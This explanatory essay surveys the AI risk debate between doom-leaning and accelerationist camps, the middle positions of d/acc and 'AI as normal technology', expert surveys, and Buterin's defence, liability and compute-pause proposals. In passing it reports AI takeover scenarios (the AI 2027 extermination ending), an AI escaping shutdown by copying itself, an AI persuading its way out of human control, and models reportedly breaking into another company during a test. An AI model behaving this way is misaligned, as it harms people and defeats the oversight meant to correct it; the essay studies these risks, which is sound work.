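# Middle positions on AI between doom and acceleration: defensive accelerationism, "AI as normal technology" and their critics

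## Who are the two camps, and what lies between them?

Commentators often describe the public debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a quarrel between two camps. One camp thinks AI will probably kill humanity, or permanently take control from it, unless governments strongly curb its development. The other wants AI built as fast as possible and regards most attempts to slow or steer the work as harmful. Some writers reject both views, and two of the alternatives are especially well documented. In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that AI is a "normal technology", a general-purpose tool, like electricity, whose large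 effects will take decades to arrive.

### The doom-leaning camp

Many people who expect disaster from AI reject the nickname "doomer", so "doom-leaning camp" is a fairer name. Their best-known spokesmen are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their thesis is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, or AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

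In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) summarizes their argument, although he does not belong to the camp. A very capable system can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and nobody can stop it, which researchers call instrumental convergence. The Earth holds many resources, and humans are the most obvious ones who might stop the system. Its designers could try to give it an explicit goal of loving and protecting people, but nobody knows how to do that in a way that would still work in the first situation they had not foreseen. Buterin calls all this a speculative hypothesis and is wary of stories with so many steps. He still thinks it worth some worry, because the arguments have held up through more than ten years of scrutiny.

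People in this camp think this danger differs from others because there may be no second attempt. Societies usually fix a technology after it has done some damage, but a hostile superintelligence might leave no one to fix it. This is why a person can favour nuclear power and faster approval of new drugs and still want AI stopped. That combination is common in the camp, though the camp's opponents tend to overlook it.

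Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. Others would put the most advanced work under a single authority, and Buterin describes two versions of that idea. In the nearer term, a multinational consortium would be in charge of building the most powerful systems. The longer-term version, called a "pivotal act", would have an AI carry out a single intervention that left humans in charge and the world easier to defend. Buterin thought in 2023 that the safety movement's main message to an ordinary AI developer was simply to stop.

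In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. In one of its two endings the AI exterminates humanity.

Some people who build AI share the doom-leaning camp's idea of it as something like another being. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares today's systems to a creature that people would prefer to see as a pile of clothes on a chair, and he warns that anyone who believes the creature is not real is "guaranteed to lose" (Clark 2025, *Import AI 431*). He is still a poor example of that camp, because he wants to tame the creature and live with it, and his company sells access to such systems.

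### The accelerationist camp

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the accelerationists' most prominent spokesman. In June 2023 he published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". That October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extended his argument to technology as a whole.

Andreessen's argument starts from growth, which he considers the source of everything good. An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He thinks markets put technology to use better than governments do, because knowledge of what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers and no planner can collect it. He calls AI a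 "universal problem solver" and expects it, together with cheap energy, to drive a loop of rising abundance and an "intelligence takeoff" to heights nobody has imagined. Since AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, he argues that slowing it down would let people die, and he calls those preventable deaths "a form of murder".

He offers little argument about the danger that worries the other camp. He puts "existential risk", the usual term for threats of human extinction or permanent collapse, first on a list of names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology. The list also includes sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. He asserts that humans always have been and always will be the masters of their technology, but gives no reason to think that AI won't be the exception.

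Andreessen closes with a list of "patron saints", starting with @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and start-up founder whom *Forbes* identified in December 2023. Verdon is most closely associated with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement and the most explicit part of the accelerationist camp. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much money and talent into reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

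People mean different things by e/acc. In the movement's manifesto, Verdon and his co-writers say they have no particular allegiance to biology as the carrier of life and intelligence. Critics took this as indifference to whether humans survive. Sympathisers replied that e/acc rests on a bet that market competition will keep AI beneficial, in which case the question of extinction hardly arises. Many people who added the letters to their social media profiles seem to have meant only that they like technology and growth. Buterin, who was sympathetic to the movement in many contexts, describes it in roughly those mild terms, as appreciating what progress has brought and wanting more of it sooner.

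### The autumn of 2023

Buterin joined the quarrel when it was at its loudest. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within days. An opinion piece in Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, described the episode as a fight between effective altruists and e/acc, and said both were authoritarian-leaning branches of one Silicon Valley ideology. That probably oversimplifies the episode, because the board's public explanation concerned Altman's candour and did not mention AI risk. But as Buterin noted at the time, much of the discussion around the dismissal was about superintelligence and whether OpenAI was moving too fast. People in both camps saw the dismissal as a defeat or a victory for their side. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours,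 a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, later recalled the camps as "really at odds with one another at the time".

Buterin published his essay ten days after the dismissal. Fortune (2023) accurately presented it as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen, but Buterin also criticized the OpenAI board for making a momentous decision on secret information and declining to explain itself. He saw the same fault in many plans to save the world, which give a small group extreme power in the hope that the group will use it wisely.

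### Four questions inside one word

Calling Buterin's position "the middle" suggests a single line from doom to acceleration, and almost anyone can claim to be at its centre. Even Andreessen says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". Meyer (2023) rejected that self-description the day after Andreessen's manifesto came out, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

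People in this dispute disagree about at least four questions: how capable AI will become and how soon, how dangerous that would be, whether anyone can steer its development, and whether anyone should slow it down. A person's answer to one does not determine their answers to the others. Andreessen expects enormous capability and sees hardly any danger in it. Someone else might think the technology is overrated and still want strict limits to protect workers or artists.

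Even an estimate of the odds of disaster does not settle which policy to support. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The technology bucket error* imagines a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of an abundant and wonderful world. Someone who accepts those numbers is an optimist in the sense that she thinks AI will probably turn out well, but she can also think that a 10% risk is far too high, given the stakes and the difficulty of changing course afterwards.

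| | How capable, how soon? | How dangerous? | Can anyone steer it? | Should anyone slow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doom-leaning camp** | Superintelligence, perhaps within years | Extinction or permanent loss of control is likely | Nobody can reliably control a superintelligence with present methods; governments can restrict who builds one | Yes, by a halt or strict international control |
| **Accelerationist camp** | A takeoff to unimagined heights | Little; delay is the real danger | Markets do it best, and planners make things worse | No, speed it up |
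| **d/acc** | Superintelligence is a serious prospect | Extinction is possible, and so is permanent tyranny | Yes, by choosing which technologies to build first | Reluctantly, and only in part |
| **Normal technology thesis** | Capability keeps growing, but the effects take decades | Accidents, misuse and inequality, much as with earlier technologies | Yes, with regulation and ordinary safety engineering | No drastic measures |

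The table simplifies views that vary within each camp, and its column on steering is ambiguous. Steering can mean controlling what a finished system does or controlling what companies build. Doom-leaning writers see no hope of controlling a finished system and place their hopes in controlling what companies build.

Buterin largely agrees with the doom-leaning camp about AI's capability and danger. He thinks AI is better seen as a new type of mind with a serious chance of becoming the dominant species on the planet, and he accepts that it could end humanity. He criticises people who treat it as "just another technology" like the telephone, the printing press and the wheel. He disagrees with the doom-leaning camp about the remedy. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, his essay favours building defensive technologies over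 giving governments control of AI in exchange for protection. He worries that a central authority strong enough to prevent extinction could also make a dictatorship permanent.

Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about whether technology needs steering. Andreessen trusts the "techno-capital machine", his term for the combination of technology and markets, to keep producing good results. Buterin points to cases in which people chose a direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about the climate moved engineers, companies and public funders to work on them. He tells followers of e/acc that d/acc is a "subspecies" of their own view, only more selective. He is torn about slowing down. He says he is very uneasy with arguments for delay, yet the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher (2025) reported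 that his follow-up essay a year later included a "soft pause", a mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, had already observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's position does not reduce to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to a premise they see in both utopian and dystopian writing, that AI is akin to a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but deny that growing capability must turn into independent power over the world. They argue that people will become more capable by using the same tools, and that firms and public bodies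 take decades to reorganise around any major invention.

The charge that the two camps share a premise fits them unequally. The premise exactly matches Clark's creature and the doom-leaning camp's view of AI. It only partly matches Andreessen's view, because he, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects machines to remain tools in human hands. But he and the doom-leaning camp both expect a takeoff, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not. On capability and speed, Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore at one end of the debate, with the doom-leaning camp, the accelerationists and Buterin all more or less opposed to them. On policy, they stand between the two camps. They want safety regulation where markets fail and a society resilient enough to absorb shocks, and they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal technology.

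The two best-known middle positions contradict each other on whether AI is just one more technology. Buterin spent a whole section of his essay arguing against that idea, and Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of it their title. They agree mainly in disliking concentrated power and preferring to make society robust. A critic who attacks both may disagree with each on a different question rather than object to moderation itself.

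### Objection, accusation, sanction

Hostile responses to such people differ in kind as well as content. An objection is an argument against a claim. An accusation is a charge against the speaker's motives or loyalty. A sanction takes away the speaker's standing, work or social ties.

Suppose an engineer called Ines writes that governments should prepare for AI-designed viruses by building vaccine plants and should leave AI research alone. One reader objects that a new virus could circle the globe before the plants delivered any doses. Another accuses her of saying this only because her friends run AI companies. The organisers of a conference on AI risk read the essay and sanction her by withdrawing her invitation to speak.

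The grade doesn't depend on tone, so a savage argument about vaccine production is still an objection, and a polite hint about Ines's friends is still an accusation. The grade also doesn't settle who is right, since her friends may really have influenced her. People publish their objections, usually with pride, but a host who quietly drops someone from a guest list writes nothing down. A record with many objections and no sanctions is therefore weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems.

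Real texts often combine objections with accusations. Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, which would commit him to objections. Some paragraphs later, he accuses the people who hold those ideas of *ressentiment*, a mix of resentment, bitterness and rage.

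## Is the AI field really split into two camps?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys fit neither camp. The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, where Katja Grace has led rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those reached. The respondents had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues.

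### Optimists who fear extinction

Grace and her colleagues told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities to possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. While 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48.4% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents expected AI to turn out well but also saw a real chance of something like extinction. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

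The researchers also said which pace of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 4.8% chose "much slower" and 15.6% "much faster". The other four-fifths chose the current speed or something close to it.

Grace's team ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10% chance, up from 5% a year earlier, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents were almost evenly divided on the pace of progress, with 34% wanting it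 faster, 29% wanting the current speed and 34% wanting it slower. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that a quarter of the answers on extinction were at 1% or below and a quarter were at 25% or above. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is fair. But if it were split into two camps of similar size, one near zero and the other near certainty, those quartiles would be close to 0% and 100%. The answers are instead spread widely, with half between 1% and 25% and a long tail of higher estimates.

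Low response rates make all of these figures less certain. A reader replying to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that many researchers who don't worry about AI never opened the survey. Grace and her colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague and offering $50, and their checks found no bias large enough to change the results much. In the fourth round, they thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

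The wording of a question matters at least as much. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the experimenters asked. People who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. So the surveys are better evidence that many researchers take both good and bad outcomes seriously than that the risk is 5% or 10%.

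### What people worry about when nobody prompts them

A University College London team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to find out whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" reflected what researchers think (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Of the researchers surveyed, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025).

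The team also asked "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the answers by hand. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts median of 10%, because a person can worry more about deepfakes from day to day and think a catastrophe fairly unlikely, yet still give the catastrophe a double-digit probability when asked. But the two results give very different impressions of the profession, and each is useful to one side of the public argument.

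Both surveys predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, but 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, against 29.1% who expected it to be bad. The sample is small, so these figures are rough, but they show the same mixture of hope and worry.

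Some experts refuse to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes three mathematics professors who put the risk at 60 to 80%, others who thought it low, and a third group who said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. A survey that accepts only percentages leaves out this third group, which belongs to neither camp.

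The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asks a standing panel of experts for forecasts that it can later check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the panel's median expert expected AI to be a "technology of the century" by 2040. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In late spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr carried in Greek, drew on the institute's surveys to conclude that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

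Readers can easily mistake what such a panel is forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct one result it had presented as a plain probability. Its staff now say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will say in 2030 that AI has followed a "rapid" scenario. This is a forecast of colleagues' opinions, which could differ considerably from the experts' own odds of rapid progress.

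### Clusters of belief

The best evidence for two camps comes from Severin Field's 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, think catastrophic risks are overstated and want advanced AI sooner. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and want more caution.

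*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes this finding as "two polarized camps". But Field's clusters are sets of opinions that tend to go together, which can happen without people dividing into two groups. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but most people don't belong to either a tall, heavy group or a short, light one. Field also counted fairly weak correlations, as low as 0.25, where one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another.

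Of his sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, combining views from different clusters.

Field thinks unfamiliarity explains part of the disagreement, because the least worried respondents knew least about the safety literature. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the first step in the doom-leaning camp's argument. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through a single AI safety fellowship programme.

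Some questions split experts in two. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 experts how concentrated control of the most advanced AI will be in 2035. Of these, 46% said a few actors will still control it, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, and few gave an answer in between. The council suspects that one group assumes better AI will always need more money and computing power, while the other assumes new methods will make it cheap. This division doesn't match the one between doom and acceleration, because someone in either camp could hold either view.

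### When the ends met

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, asking 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to work out why they disagreed. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

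At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. After weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. In one of the best they found, independent evaluators conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

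The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Severe harm could mean extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) pointed out this unexpected overlap. Much of the disagreement is apparently about timing. The sceptics thought that changes this large happen slowly, but they weren't confident that AI is harmless.

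The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the exercise can't show how many others hold views between theirs. It does suggest that more conversation between the camps would not, by itself, lead people to middle positions.

### How the middle drops out of sight

People who post a lot about a contested subject tend to hold stronger views than people who don't. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that 6% of American adults on Twitter wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics, and that these heavy posters were more likely than other users to place themselves at the ends of the political spectrum. The sociologist Chris Bail argues in *Breaking the Social Media Prism* (2021) that such platforms distort people's view of one another. Extreme users gain attention and status by posting, while moderates often keep quiet because they have little to gain and may be attacked. Everyone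 else then assumes that the people who post are typical, and thinks the other side is more extreme than it is.

Suppose that of 100 AI researchers, ten are sure of doom, ten are sure of utopia and 80 are unsure. If the 20 who are sure each post ten times a week and the others post once, those 20 write 200 of the week's 280 posts. To a reader who follows all 100, the field would look split into two camps, even though 80 of the researchers belong to neither.

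The surveys by AI Impacts, Field and the London team don't show whether AI researchers post in this pattern. They measured opinions, and none of them counted posts or tested what each camp believes about the other. O'Donovan and colleagues come closest, because they compare researchers' worries with a debate they think a few people dominate. Applying Bail's account to AI is therefore an inference from American party politics. It is plausible, though the AI dispute differs in that many of its loudest participants are eminent scientists and company founders, whom readers have good reason to notice.

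Journalists also look for contrast. Field introduces the subject with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who puts it at effectively zero. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington state public affairs broadcaster TVW, sets LeCun against Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its only mention of people in between is Scher's statement that the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The survey question behind that figure also covered a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines about the survey's 2023 round likewise reduced a long questionnaire to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

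People who attend events on AI risk are also self-selected. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40 and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but someone who learned about the field by attending such events would think researchers were far more worried than they are.

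### The public

The public is more pessimistic about AI than researchers are. In Pew's 2025 survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found a similar gap, with 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public viewing AI's long-term impact favourably.

In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Combining the two answers may make the public look more certain than it is. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

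In a Russian poll, nearly two-thirds of respondents chose an answer between the extremes. Naked Science and Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 41% thought the fears "rather" justified and 24% "rather" exaggerated, while 18% called them definitely justified and 7% definitely exaggerated.

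### Moderate odds and moderate policies

Moderate estimates of AI risk need not go with moderate policies, and an estimate may depend on which policies the forecaster expects. One of Hanania's readers noted that some optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates of risk may depend on drastic policies, and it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason to do nothing.

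Many Americans think AI could destroy humanity, yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they want to slow its development rather than stop it.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of AI progress they would prefer, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Respondents could therefore choose "somewhat slower" without addressing the hardest part of such a policy, which is who would make every company and country comply and how much power that would take.

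## What does defensive accelerationism propose?

Like Andreessen, Buterin starts *My techno-optimism* with the good that technology has done. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, where the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward show up as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. If progress saves this many lives, delaying it must cause deaths. He complains that bioethicists too often give more weight to 20 deaths in a failed experiment than to 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment.

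Buterin makes an exception for AI. He compares its rise to humans overtaking monkeys, and he would worry about it even if extinction were impossible. He asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would like to live in, and most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, where machines make all the important decisions and humans are, in his view, their pets. He doubts that humans could stay in charge by giving orders. He suggests that an adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could soon talk the child into signing a release. He also fears that AI could strengthen human dictators. Old empires couldn't watch everyone, so opponents could hide and regroup. But OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he thinks similar tools could let a handful of people rule a whole country.

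The last step concerns who chooses what gets built. Buterin says that "maximize profit" will not by itself lead to the right technologies. His two examples, the ozone layer and solar power, support different policies. Governments saved the ozone layer mainly by restricting harmful chemicals, while solar power improved because people paid to develop it. Buterin's first essay relies mostly on the second approach, building the right things faster.

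### What the "d" stands for

The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. "Differential" means the order of inventions matters. For example, a vaccine should arrive before the virus it stops. Buterin credits this idea to effective altruists, who call it differential technology development.

Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc: one year later* why he wants to combine defence, decentralisation and acceleration. He argues that spreading technology widely without favouring defence may prevent one dictatorship, but leaves a world where attacking is easy. Sooner or later there is a catastrophe, or somebody offers protection and stays in power for good. Putting defence under central control is also risky, because the centre can itself be the source of the danger. His example is Covid, where government-funded research may have started the pandemic and the World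 Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Decentralised defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and lets whoever cheats get ahead. He concedes that slowing things down can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons.

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. *My techno-optimism* illustrates it with geography. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and Buterin thinks it could survive this way partly because mountains make it hard to invade. Mountains also protected the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia. The flat, open Eurasian steppe had the opposite kind of government. Buterin concludes that free societies do best where defence is easy. But these are a few chosen cases. Afghanistan's mountains have also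 hindered invaders, and it has not developed a government like Switzerland's, so easy defence probably makes free government more feasible but isn't enough to produce it.

Buterin also argues that a society has less need to police people if it can protect itself easily. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to spy on everyone to catch hackers, and if vaccines come quickly, nobody needs to hunt down superspreaders. Buterin had seen how badly leaderless groups handle punishment. When he proposed letting users of Gitcoin Grants, a crowdfunding scheme for public projects, pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to increase it, many of them hated the idea. Communities often hand decisions about punishment to a central board, and he hopes defensive technology will give them fewer to make.

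### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and splits the world of atoms into large and small scales. At the large scale, he thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure compared with missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example of a working technology is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. Small-scale defences protect against disease and include air filters and far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs in the air.

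In the world of bits, he separates cases where people can easily agree on who the attacker is from cases where they can't. The first kind is cyber defence. One of his favourite tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. A person could use a digital passport to prove she is a unique citizen of some country without revealing which citizen she is. A website could then keep out large numbers of fake accounts without collecting names.

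Informational defence deals with disputes over what is true. Buterin admires Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm favours notes that users from across the political spectrum approve, rather than simply the most popular ones, which makes it hard for one faction to use the system against another.

Buterin admits that the categories overlap. Nuclear technology favours attackers when used in weapons but neither side when used to generate power. Some of the informational tools he proposes mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement, and he accepts that calling this "defence" is a stretch.

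### How to stop a pandemic without a commander

Buterin's 2025 essay includes an invented story about a new virus in 2042. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Within about a day of the virus being sequenced, pocket air testers get a software update to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because their buildings already filter the air. About 60% of people put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Two months later the virus is gone, although it might have been five times worse than Covid twenty years earlier.

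He gives rough figures for such defences in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), his reply to Kokotajlo and colleagues. He guesses that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a general boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18.

In an invented example, an attacker infects 100 people with an engineered virus, and without defences each case infects six more people about five days later. The fifth round of infections, on day 25, brings about 780,000 new cases. With Buterin's figure for better air, each case infects 1.5 others, and the fifth round brings about 760 new cases. If testing also works as well as he hopes, each case infects only 0.5 others, and the fifth round brings about three. He wants vaccines to reach people within a month of an outbreak, by which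 time the filters and tests would have contained this one.

No central authority has to direct any of this during the outbreak. Building owners have already installed the filters, people test themselves, and local hospitals can make the vaccine from published instructions. But these defences depend on how many people take part. If the filters cover only half the places where people catch the virus, and only 60% of infected people test and isolate, each case still infects 2.25 others. The fifth round brings nearly 5,800 cases, and the outbreak is still growing. That is less than 1% of the number without defences, which gives the vaccine a much better chance, but someone still has to stop the remaining spread.

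Buterin says that a 10- to 20-fold reduction in transmission would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a 20-fold reduction would stop it but a tenfold one wouldn't.

### Liability first, then perhaps a pause

Buterin thought the most compelling objection to his first essay came from people worried about AI safety. They said that building defences is a fine plan if strong AI is fifty years away, but that strong AI might be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, somebody must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that he had offered only "vague appeals" on this point. He then asked what regulation he would support if AI were very risky and perhaps five years away.

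Buterin was wary of rules tied to current technology. California's SB-1047, a bill that failed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. He had defended the bill against claims that it threatened open-source AI. But soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model comparable to the best for a reported $6 million. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from regulation.

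His first choice is therefore liability, which lets people sue for harm that an AI causes. He would start with users, since they decide what the AI does. Liable users would want tools that reliably follow their intentions, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", so companies would have a reason to sell those instead of independent agents. But some users are anonymous or have little money, so he would also hold liable the deployers who offer AI as a service and the developers who build it. More unusually, he would include the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI hacked a laboratory's DNA synthesiser and made a virus with it, the laboratory would have to pay, so laboratories would have a reason to secure their machines.

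Liability works only if a court and a solvent defendant survive the harm, and Buterin acknowledges that it would do little about armies. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would want the ability to impose the soft pause, which would cut available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

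One way to do this would be to put a chip in industrial AI hardware that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not stop one country's computers and leave another's running. Consumer devices would not have the chip. Until the bodies withheld a signature, developers could carry on almost as before.

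Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, since all three signatures are necessary. This gives each body a lot of power, which is in tension with Buterin's distrust of small groups with emergency powers. But the power could only stop everyone at once, so nobody could use it to get ahead. In 2023 Buterin ran nine social media polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or everyone wait ten years for it. Waiting got the most votes in every poll. The polls were small and mostly reached his own followers, so they are weak evidence of public opinion, but the results are consistent with his design for a pause that applies to everyone.

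He calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. If a supercomputer can do something dangerous today, he expects a laptop to be able to do it about five years later. The point of the delay is to finish the defences before then.

### Defending against a hostile superintelligence

In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the same scenario has cancer and ageing cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

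He makes a similar argument about hacking. An AI that only the attacker has would find many flaws in existing software. But if developers have a comparable AI, they can find the flaws before releasing the code, so he expects computer security to favour defence in the end. He acknowledges that many security experts are less optimistic. Against a superhumanly persuasive AI, he would give each person a slightly weaker AI that runs on their own device and works only for them. In a short crisis, it might be enough for politicians, officials and key company staff to have one.

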